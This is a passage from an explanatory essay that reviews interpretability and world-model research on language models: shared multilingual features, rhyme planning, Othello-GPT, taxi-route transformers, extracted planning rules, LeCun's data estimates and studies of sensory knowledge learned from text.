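These abstractions also extend beyond human languages. Wu and colleagues found that a model's representation of "5+3" was closer to that of "two plus six" than to those of expressions with a different value, so the model had represented the result as well as the symbols. When Llama-3 processed program code, the representations in its middle layers were often closest to ordinary English words for what came next.

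Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model uses such shared representations by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced words for "cold" in all three languages. The swap to synonyms needed about four times the usual activation, which may be outside the model's normal range. But features taken from an English prompt shouldn't have worked in Chinese if each language had separate mechanisms.

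### Intermediate steps and the return to tokens

Middle layers can also represent things that neither the question nor the answer mentions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, so the model combined a reasoning step with an association it had probably memorised.

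The late layers then have to produce a token in the right form. Llama-3's activations for Chinese text returned to Chinese only at the very end. In sums, the correct digit and its English word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, when the digit became more likely. Cheng and colleagues also found that their classifiers got better again at detecting particular words after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output words. When Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations, the languages shared the most features in the middle of the model and far fewer at the beginning and end.

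### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model that can represent "Texas" without writing it might also represent a word that it will write later. LeCun denied this, telling Fridman that language models "just produce one word after the other instinctively". Rhyming couplets are a good test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model could improvise the second line until it needed a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

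Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model was more likely to end the line with "habit", and it changed the earlier words to fit. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

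Four studies looked for the same behaviour in open models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) took the average difference in the model's internal numbers between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at the end of the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) adjusted features for the rhyme at the same place. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) replaced the numbers at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

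| Study | Models | Place of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Line ended with the added word in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line | Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8 to 14 billion | End of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases |
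| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3, 27 billion | Line break | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, 32 billion, and Llama-3.1, 70 billion | Line break | Almost no effect |
| Jacopin | Small open models, up to 2.6 billion | Line break | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

It matters where researchers make the change, because a change at the end of the first line may only alter the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that generated the second line without planning, and used that record only when it reached the last word, would also switch to the new rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B may well work like this, since Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the numbers at the line break, but changing those numbers had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, control over the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the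 line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, were responsible for most of this shift.

Better evidence of planning comes from the words before the rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one of Maar's models tended to end the next line with "every trick". When the researchers pushed it towards rhymes with "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain", so the push changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet, and asked each model to complete what remained. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words had made that rhyme more likely.

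Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test and found little such effect. They pushed Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme, but the words it wrote on the way didn't make that rhyme any easier to complete than the original words did. However, they kept pushing the model during the test, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words. Maar's test avoids this problem and is probably more sensitive. In both studies, planning was weaker in smaller models.

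Planning one word ahead is easier to demonstrate than planning further ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 chose "an" over 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When they switched off the features that represent the coming word, the larger model made more mistakes on sentences that needed "an".

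Anthropic has since reported a similar result in a more capable model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to translate a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, and another copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions mention "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 reaches the end of the carrot couplet. This is weaker evidence than Lindsey's interventions, because the descriptions are sometimes wrong.

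LeCun's claim is therefore too strong. Some language models choose part of an answer before they produce it. Maar and colleagues also found this planning in models without instruction tuning, so word prediction seems to be enough to teach it. But planning may be uncommon in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui's simple probe predicted the token eight places ahead in general text no better than word frequencies did, although it could have missed a plan for the content of a sentence. Choosing a rhyme is also much simpler than what LeCun usually means by planning, which is a search through possible actions.

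### Human and model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, provides the most direct evidence that models' abstractions differ from people's. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. Participants in those experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

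Shani and colleagues took the internal numbers for each item from more than 40 models and used the k-means algorithm to group items whose numbers were close together. They compared these groups with human categories on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, but the numbers they assign to words before the first layer already scored about 0.45. The 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a model from 2018, reached 0.60. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns from which words appear near one another, did about as well as many recent models. Much of the information about broad categories is evidently available from co-occurrence statistics, without elaborate processing in the layers. This supports the view that models get much of their abstraction from the words people use.

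The models did worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues checked whether the numbers for "robin" were closer than those for "penguin" to the numbers for "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. It was weaker still in the layers that best separated the categories, which suggests that these layers lose some of the finer distinctions within categories as they separate them. However, distance from the category name is only one way to encode typicality, and a model might encode the fact that penguins are unusual birds elsewhere.

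The third finding is about compression. Shani and colleagues scored each set of groups as

L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and β sets the balance between the two. If you divide eight kitchen objects into two groups of four, naming the group gives 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify an object. With eight groups of one, it gives all 3 bits, so there is no compression. A lower L means a better balance between using few bits and keeping similar things together. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep richer and less efficient concepts.

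The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The k-means algorithm picks groups that make D small, and D is calculated from the model's numbers. People formed their categories without those numbers, so their categories were almost bound to score worse. Models may still compress concepts more than people do, but the typicality results are better evidence for this. The researchers found no correlation between L and scores on a broad test of knowledge, so it is unclear whether more compression makes a model less capable.

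### Does abstraction come first?

When a trained language model processes text, it abstracts before it predicts a word. The numbers pass through a representation that languages share before they become a particular Chinese or English token. LeCun, however, thinks a language model can predict words without abstracting first.

Training adjusts all the layers together, rather than in order, because they share the same next-token loss. Shani and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo-7B at 57 stages of training. The match between the model's groups and human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, also found that the phase in which a model composes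 meaning takes up fewer layers as training continues. They report initial evidence that this composition, rather than next-word prediction itself, is the main reason middle layers are so good at predicting brain activity in people taking in language.

A JEPA trains its encoder and predictor together, so it doesn't strictly learn abstractions first either. But it predicts features that it is still learning, while a language model predicts fixed tokens and forms whatever abstractions help it predict them.

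People had already made some of those abstractions when they settled on words such as "bird" and "furniture". But writers don't supply others, such as the intermediate step through Texas in a sentence about Dallas or the link between English "small" and French "petit", so the network had to learn these from many texts. A narrower version of LeCun's claim still holds, which is that text lets a network learn abstractions without a separate training target for them, because people have already chosen units worth predicting.

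## How predicting a sequence can require tracking the state behind it

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas, it represents Texas because doing so helps it predict "Austin". Ilya Sutskever thinks the need to predict text makes models represent much more than this. In March 2023, he told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that text has statistical patterns because something in the world produced them, so a network has to represent what produced those patterns to compress them.

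When Patel asked whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance, Sutskever's examples of underlying causes were people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. The dispute about physical knowledge concerns objects such as a glass, which affects the text only through what a writer noticed or imagined. Even if Sutskever is right about next-token prediction, a network could learn a good model of writers but only a patchy model of physical objects.

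The argument also depends on how well the network has to predict. For small artificial processes, we can work out exactly what perfect prediction requires.

### What an ideal predictor has to remember

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after what it will output next. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to infer the state from the digits.

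The best way to do this is to keep a probability for each state and update it after every digit:

P(s′ after x) = Σ P(s) × P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

Here x is the new digit, P(s) is the probability of state s before x appeared, and P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that a process in state s writes x and moves to state s′. The sum runs over all states s. Dividing by P(x), the total probability of the digit, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

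Suppose the three states are equally likely at first and the first digit is 1. The process can't have been in Zero. The probability that it was in One and produced a 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it was in Random and produced a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. One is therefore twice as likely as Random to have produced the digit. Since Random follows One and Zero follows Random, the process is now in Random with a probability of 2/3 and in Zero with a probability of 1/3.

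| Digits so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network could treat these two histories alike without predicting the next digit any worse. But if the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that had treated the histories alike would no longer have the information to predict that later digit.

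Stories work in a similar way. A remark about the weather could follow either "The glass rolled off the table" or "The glass rolled across the table". But only the first makes it likely that someone will fetch a broom several sentences later, because the glass may have broken.

Theory shows that a network carrying a running summary forward must keep all such distinctions to predict the next token perfectly. This is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier digits instead.

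#### The same probabilities inside transformers

Shai and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on sequences from such processes. They then checked whether weighted sums of each network's internal numbers could be fitted to match the belief state, which here means the list of probabilities in a row of the table.

One of their processes has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Using the probe, the researchers found a close copy of this fractal in the transformer's last layer. A probe fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced it on the remaining 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone had not created the pattern.

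The researchers used another process to test whether a transformer keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for predicting the next token. This process generates two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Differences between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while differences in next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to find it.

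These results support Sutskever's argument for extremely simple processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In natural language, the list of probabilities would be far longer than the list of numbers in the network, so a language model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict what the model would drop. Shai and colleagues also didn't change the belief states to see whether the predictions changed with them, but experiments on a board game have included this kind of test.

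### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A list of moves records only where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the colours on the board from the moves.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules or board, and nothing in the tokens indicated that square C4 is next to B4. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

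On new games, the championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers also trained a version without any games that begin with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

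Li and colleagues then fitted probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. On the network trained on random games, a small nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network. A linear probe misclassified at least 20.4% of squares even on the trained network.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this internal board, the researchers changed it. For example, they might pick a white disc on E6 and adjust the network's internal numbers, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe indicated a black disc there. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered one. In 1,000 such tests, it wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 tests, which used boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and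 2.59. The network can't have memorised which moves are legal on those boards, because they never occurred in its training data.

#### "Mine" and "yours"

The need for a nonlinear probe weakened this evidence, because a more complicated probe can compute part of the answer itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed that need by showing that the same network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, which is why a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal numbers couldn't give its colour.

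A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was correct on 99.6% of squares, while one for colours never exceeded about 75%. The edits also became much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers to the internal numbers at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

Othello-GPT is therefore a much better example of a learned and causal world model than the sentiment neuron. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

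#### Shortcuts and local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it doesn't always work out the board first. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, and the network may be able to find them with simpler rules. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

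The network's representation of the board also seems to come from shortcuts. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, cites one in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025): if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. This rule is wrong if someone plays on A4 first and on B4 later. Spiegel sees such rules as a sign that the network has learned about its training data rather than the game. He argues that next-token prediction will usually favour anything that is easier to learn than a world model.

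The earlier results still hold, because the local rules together produce a board that is correct on more than 99% of squares, and the network uses that board to choose its moves. But the rules make the network more likely to fail in unusual games where several of them are wrong at once.

Spiegel's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Othello consists entirely of symbols. The list of moves determines the position, and two people can play a whole game with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can recover a state that the sequence determines, but sentences determine very little of most physical scenes. Even an ideal predictor could only assign probabilities to the details a sentence leaves open.

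### Directions through Manhattan

A model can make almost perfect predictions without representing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and can choose any column that isn't full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that always gives all seven columns the same probability will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it ignores the discs.

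Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model identifies exactly which next tokens are legal after every possible sequence, it allows the same sequences as the true rules. Their game shows that a model that is *nearly* always right can still be very far from the true rules.

They therefore designed two tests that compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the right continuations after each. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

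The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the starting point and the destination, followed by directions such as north or south-west. One set of sequences contained the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. A second, "noisy" set contained the shortest routes after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third set contained random walks.

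| Training routes | Legal next turns (%) | Same state treated alike (%) | Real differences between states found (%) | Valid routes without detours (%) | Valid routes with 10% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Noisy shortest | nearly 100 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | nearly 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

To create the detours in the table, the researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid and 97% were the shortest possible. Replacing just 1% of its turns reduced the share of valid routes to 69%. Detours affected the random-walk model much less, and 74% of its routes were still valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the turns.

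Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

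They found similar problems with Othello and seating puzzles. The Othello-GPT trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board, while the one trained on random games did well. GPT-4 solved all their three-person seating puzzles when the clues settled who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored only 21% on compression.

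### The map inside the random-walk model

The compression and distinction tests examine only a model's output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map.

For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the closest of the resulting patterns, with an accuracy of at least 90% for 99.6% of intersections. They also trained a probe for each direction to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were correct for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections not used in training. The model therefore represents both where the taxi is and where a turn would take it, so it contains much of a transition model.

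Beckmann and colleagues then changed the taxi's position in the model's internal state. They subtracted the pattern for its true position and added the pattern for another intersection, one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the correct turn from the new position. When they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, the model chose that turn in only 8% of tests.

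#### Why the model still makes illegal turns

The model has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. When the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger than it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. Many of these mix-ups still lead to a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

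The harmful mistakes are most common late in long rides, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Moments when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left account for 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated to repeat the mapping test. This also explains why the model did badly on the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had the correct position when the two routes met, and the errors came later, during the long continuations.

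Vafa and colleagues' check with random errors couldn't rule this out, because a model that mistakes one intersection for another makes systematic errors. Their conclusion that the random-walk model has an incoherent map now looks wrong. But Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1, and the share of successful rides in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

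In the shortest-route model, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues' method could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and their probe found the next intersection only 23.5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the right position in 91% of cases, perhaps because busy intersections count for more in an average over rides. The model did learn the rough direction of the destination, and it used that to choose its turns. Knowing the direction and some memorised routes would be enough to navigate well until a road was closed.

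### Changing the training or the data

A model that doesn't learn the map from shortest routes through next-token prediction might learn it with a more demanding target. Zhong and colleagues trained models on these routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later internal states. The compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and with 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. But precision, one part of the distinction test, fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

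Changing the data had a far larger effect. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, the compression score was 0.10 with shortest routes and 0.50 with random walks. The random-walk data was also much larger, at 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million. But a model the same size as the random-walk model scored only 0.05 when trained on 1.7 billion tokens of noisy shortest routes. The variety of the routes evidently matters more than their number. Random walks include turns that shortest routes avoid, so the training data includes where those turns lead.

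The shape of the network also makes a difference. Teoh and colleagues kept the 48 layers of the original random-walk model but made each one much narrower, which cut the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 88 million. Beckmann and colleagues compared models of both shapes in their severe detour test, which about three-quarters of the time forces the turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The narrow model completed 77.5% of rides and the wide one 63.1%.

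Adding next-latent prediction to the narrow model raised this only to 78.5%, a much smaller gain than the ten points Teoh and colleagues found with random detours. It had a clearer effect on the map, raising the probe's accuracy at finding the next intersection from 81.9% to 94.8%, as we would expect from the new target.

### Rules that a planner can use

The Manhattan model uses its map only to choose the next turn. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner extracted complete rules from transformers and gave those rules to an ordinary planning program.

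STRIPS is a standard notation for planning problems. A state is a list of true facts, and each action is defined by its preconditions and by the facts it makes true or false. For example, to stack block A on block B, a gripper must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, the gripper is empty, and B's top is no longer free.

The researchers trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of actions in each of five settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The task was to predict whether each action was possible, given the ones before it. The answer depends on the *latest* action that affected each precondition. If the gripper has put something on B and taken it off again ten times, only the last of these actions matters. The researchers therefore replaced the usual attention mechanism with stick-breaking attention, in which action i gives an earlier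 action j the weight

w(i, j) = S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1))

Here S(i, j) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how relevant action j is to action i. If an action between j and i has a relevance of 1, the weight on j falls to 0.

With eight blocks, this model classified every action correctly in 99.8% of test sequences, which were up to four times as long as those in training. Two transformers with standard attention did so in 23.7% and 36.3% of them, although both had scored above 99% on the training data.

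To extract the rules, Núñez-Molina and colleagues checked which facts each model predicted to be true after every action, and recorded what changed. With rules extracted from the short training sequences, the planning program solved every test problem in four settings and 98% of the problems in the fifth, a maze. This was true even for the two standard transformers, which had learned the right rules but failed to apply them over long sequences, much as the random-walk model lost its position on long rides.

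These transformers learned a transition model that a planner can use to reach new goals from new starting points. But their training data contained much more information about states than ordinary text does. About half of the actions in the training sequences were impossible, and the researchers labelled them as such. They also added tokens that set each fact at the start of a sequence and tested facts at the end, so the models didn't have to discover which facts describe the world. Novelists don't list everything that is true at the end of a scene, and they describe few attempts at impossible actions.

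### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict a physical system very well without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

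A likely reason is that a model can predict orbits without knowing the force behind them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. A planet's past positions determine its ellipse, and the ellipse is enough to predict where the planet will go next. A model needs the force only at the top of Jacob Andreas's scale, where it has to predict the effect of a heavier Sun. If the training data contains only undisturbed orbits, learning about gravity would do little to improve the predictions of a network that has already learned ellipses.

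According to Beckmann and colleagues, the same study found that sequence models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves, even when the states differ in other ways. Their own results suggest that this grouping can be a stage in learning. Early in training, a model trained on random walks grouped intersections by their legal turns. It later learned to tell individual intersections apart, while keeping much of the grouping. Telling them apart helped it predict the walks, because two intersections with the same legal turns soon lead to places where the legal turns differ.

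Sutskever's argument therefore holds under two conditions. Different states must lead to different continuations in the training data often enough to affect the loss. Training must also make it easier for the network to learn a compact representation of the state than a collection of shortcuts that predict the data equally well.

Ordinary text meets the first condition for some physical facts but not others. A story in which a glass breaks usually continues differently from one in which it survives, because somebody sweeps up the pieces, cuts a foot or apologises. But whether the glass fell 70 or 80 centimetres hardly ever affects how the story continues.

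## What text carries about colour, place and touch

Writers seldom give exact distances, but they often mention colours, towns, smells and textures. How much a model can learn about them from text bears on LeCun's fourth premise, that text contains too little information about the physical world. He often defends this premise by counting bytes.

### Bytes of text and bytes of vision

In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that a language model trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes per second, so the child has received

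16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is almost 60 times as much data as the language model gets. In 2026, he gave Gamble a lower estimate for the child, based on one byte per second for each nerve fibre and about a million fibres per eye. He also gave a higher estimate for text, so the two amounts came out roughly equal.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
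| Bytes per second from the eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Bytes of vision | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10^13 | about 10^14 |
| Time a person would need to read the text | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |
| Vision divided by text | about 60 | about 1 |

The figure for vision fell by a factor of ten because LeCun assumed a slower optic nerve. The figure for text rose about fivefold, but the time needed to read it rose only 2.4-fold. If he assumed the same reading speed, he must also have counted about four bytes per token instead of two. Both counts are reasonable, because the size of a text in bytes depends partly on the encoding. Two bytes can store a token's number in a vocabulary of up to 65,536, while the letters of an average English token take up four or five.

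LeCun drew much the same conclusion from both calculations, that training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. But with the 2026 figures, he can no longer argue that the child has simply received more data, so he has to argue that a byte of vision teaches more about the physical world than a byte of text. A byte count can't show that. A 640 by 480 camera filming random static for 16,000 hours would record about 1.6 × 10^15 bytes, more than either estimate for the child, and nobody could learn anything from the footage.

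A better measure is how much the data reduces uncertainty about a particular question. Suppose a glass was equally likely to break or survive a fall. An uncompressed photo of the floor takes 921,600 bytes and the word "broken" takes six, but each removes one bit of uncertainty about whether the glass broke. The photo also shows where the shards are, which the word doesn't. We therefore have to test which facts text carries, one kind at a time.

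### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. Because such a model receives only the expressions, they conclude that it can't learn this relation from its training.

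Their best-known illustration is a story about two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. This works for small talk. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks how well it works on the second island. Later, a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it doesn't know what words like "coconut" and "stick" refer to.

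The octopus lacks relevant text as well as experience, which weakens the story. It has read only two people's messages, while a language model has read a lot about bears, ropes and catapults. A current model can give sensible advice about the bear, but people have written such advice down, so this doesn't refute Bender and Koller either. The catapult is the better test because it is a new invention.

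Another reply, made in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), is that informed people disagree about the role of grounding in perception in human meaning, so a lack of grounding can't automatically disqualify language models. The paper proposes looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. *Language writ large* (2025) agrees with Bender and Koller that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that constraints inherent in language at a large scale may partly explain why the models' answers are coherent.

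Such constraints might let a model learn from text alone that orange lies between red and yellow, and that pink is closer to red than to green. It would then know how the colours relate to one another without having seen any of them. Bender and Koller could still say that it doesn't know what "red" means, but it would have a good part of what LeCun calls a model of the world.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about information rather than meaning. Many different states of the world can produce the same sentence, so the sentence isn't enough to identify a single state, and they doubt that more text alone would fix this. This is a bigger problem for the details of a single scene than for lasting facts, such as where Paris is or what colour blood is. Thousands of writers mention those facts in different contexts, and each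 mention rules out some possibilities.

### Colour, pitch and taste

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The two were significantly similar in structure, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, tones or tastes are. Each prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with ratings from people, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. The researchers averaged ten ratings from each model for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements.

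| Sense | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The low score for consonants is better than it looks, because the human participants did not agree closely either. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups' judgements correlated at only 0.46. For pitch, the models rated two notes an octave apart as unusually similar, a well-known effect among people in Western cultures.

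GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the average of the other models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each). This suggests that its better colour ratings came from more or better text. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained without images, and their correlations for colour, pitch and loudness were all above 0.6.

The colour result has a serious weakness, though. The prompts described each colour with a hex code, which lists the amounts of red, green and blue. One purple, for example, was #A020F0, which stands for 160 red, 32 green and 240 blue. A model that could read these codes could compare the numbers without knowing anything about how colours look.

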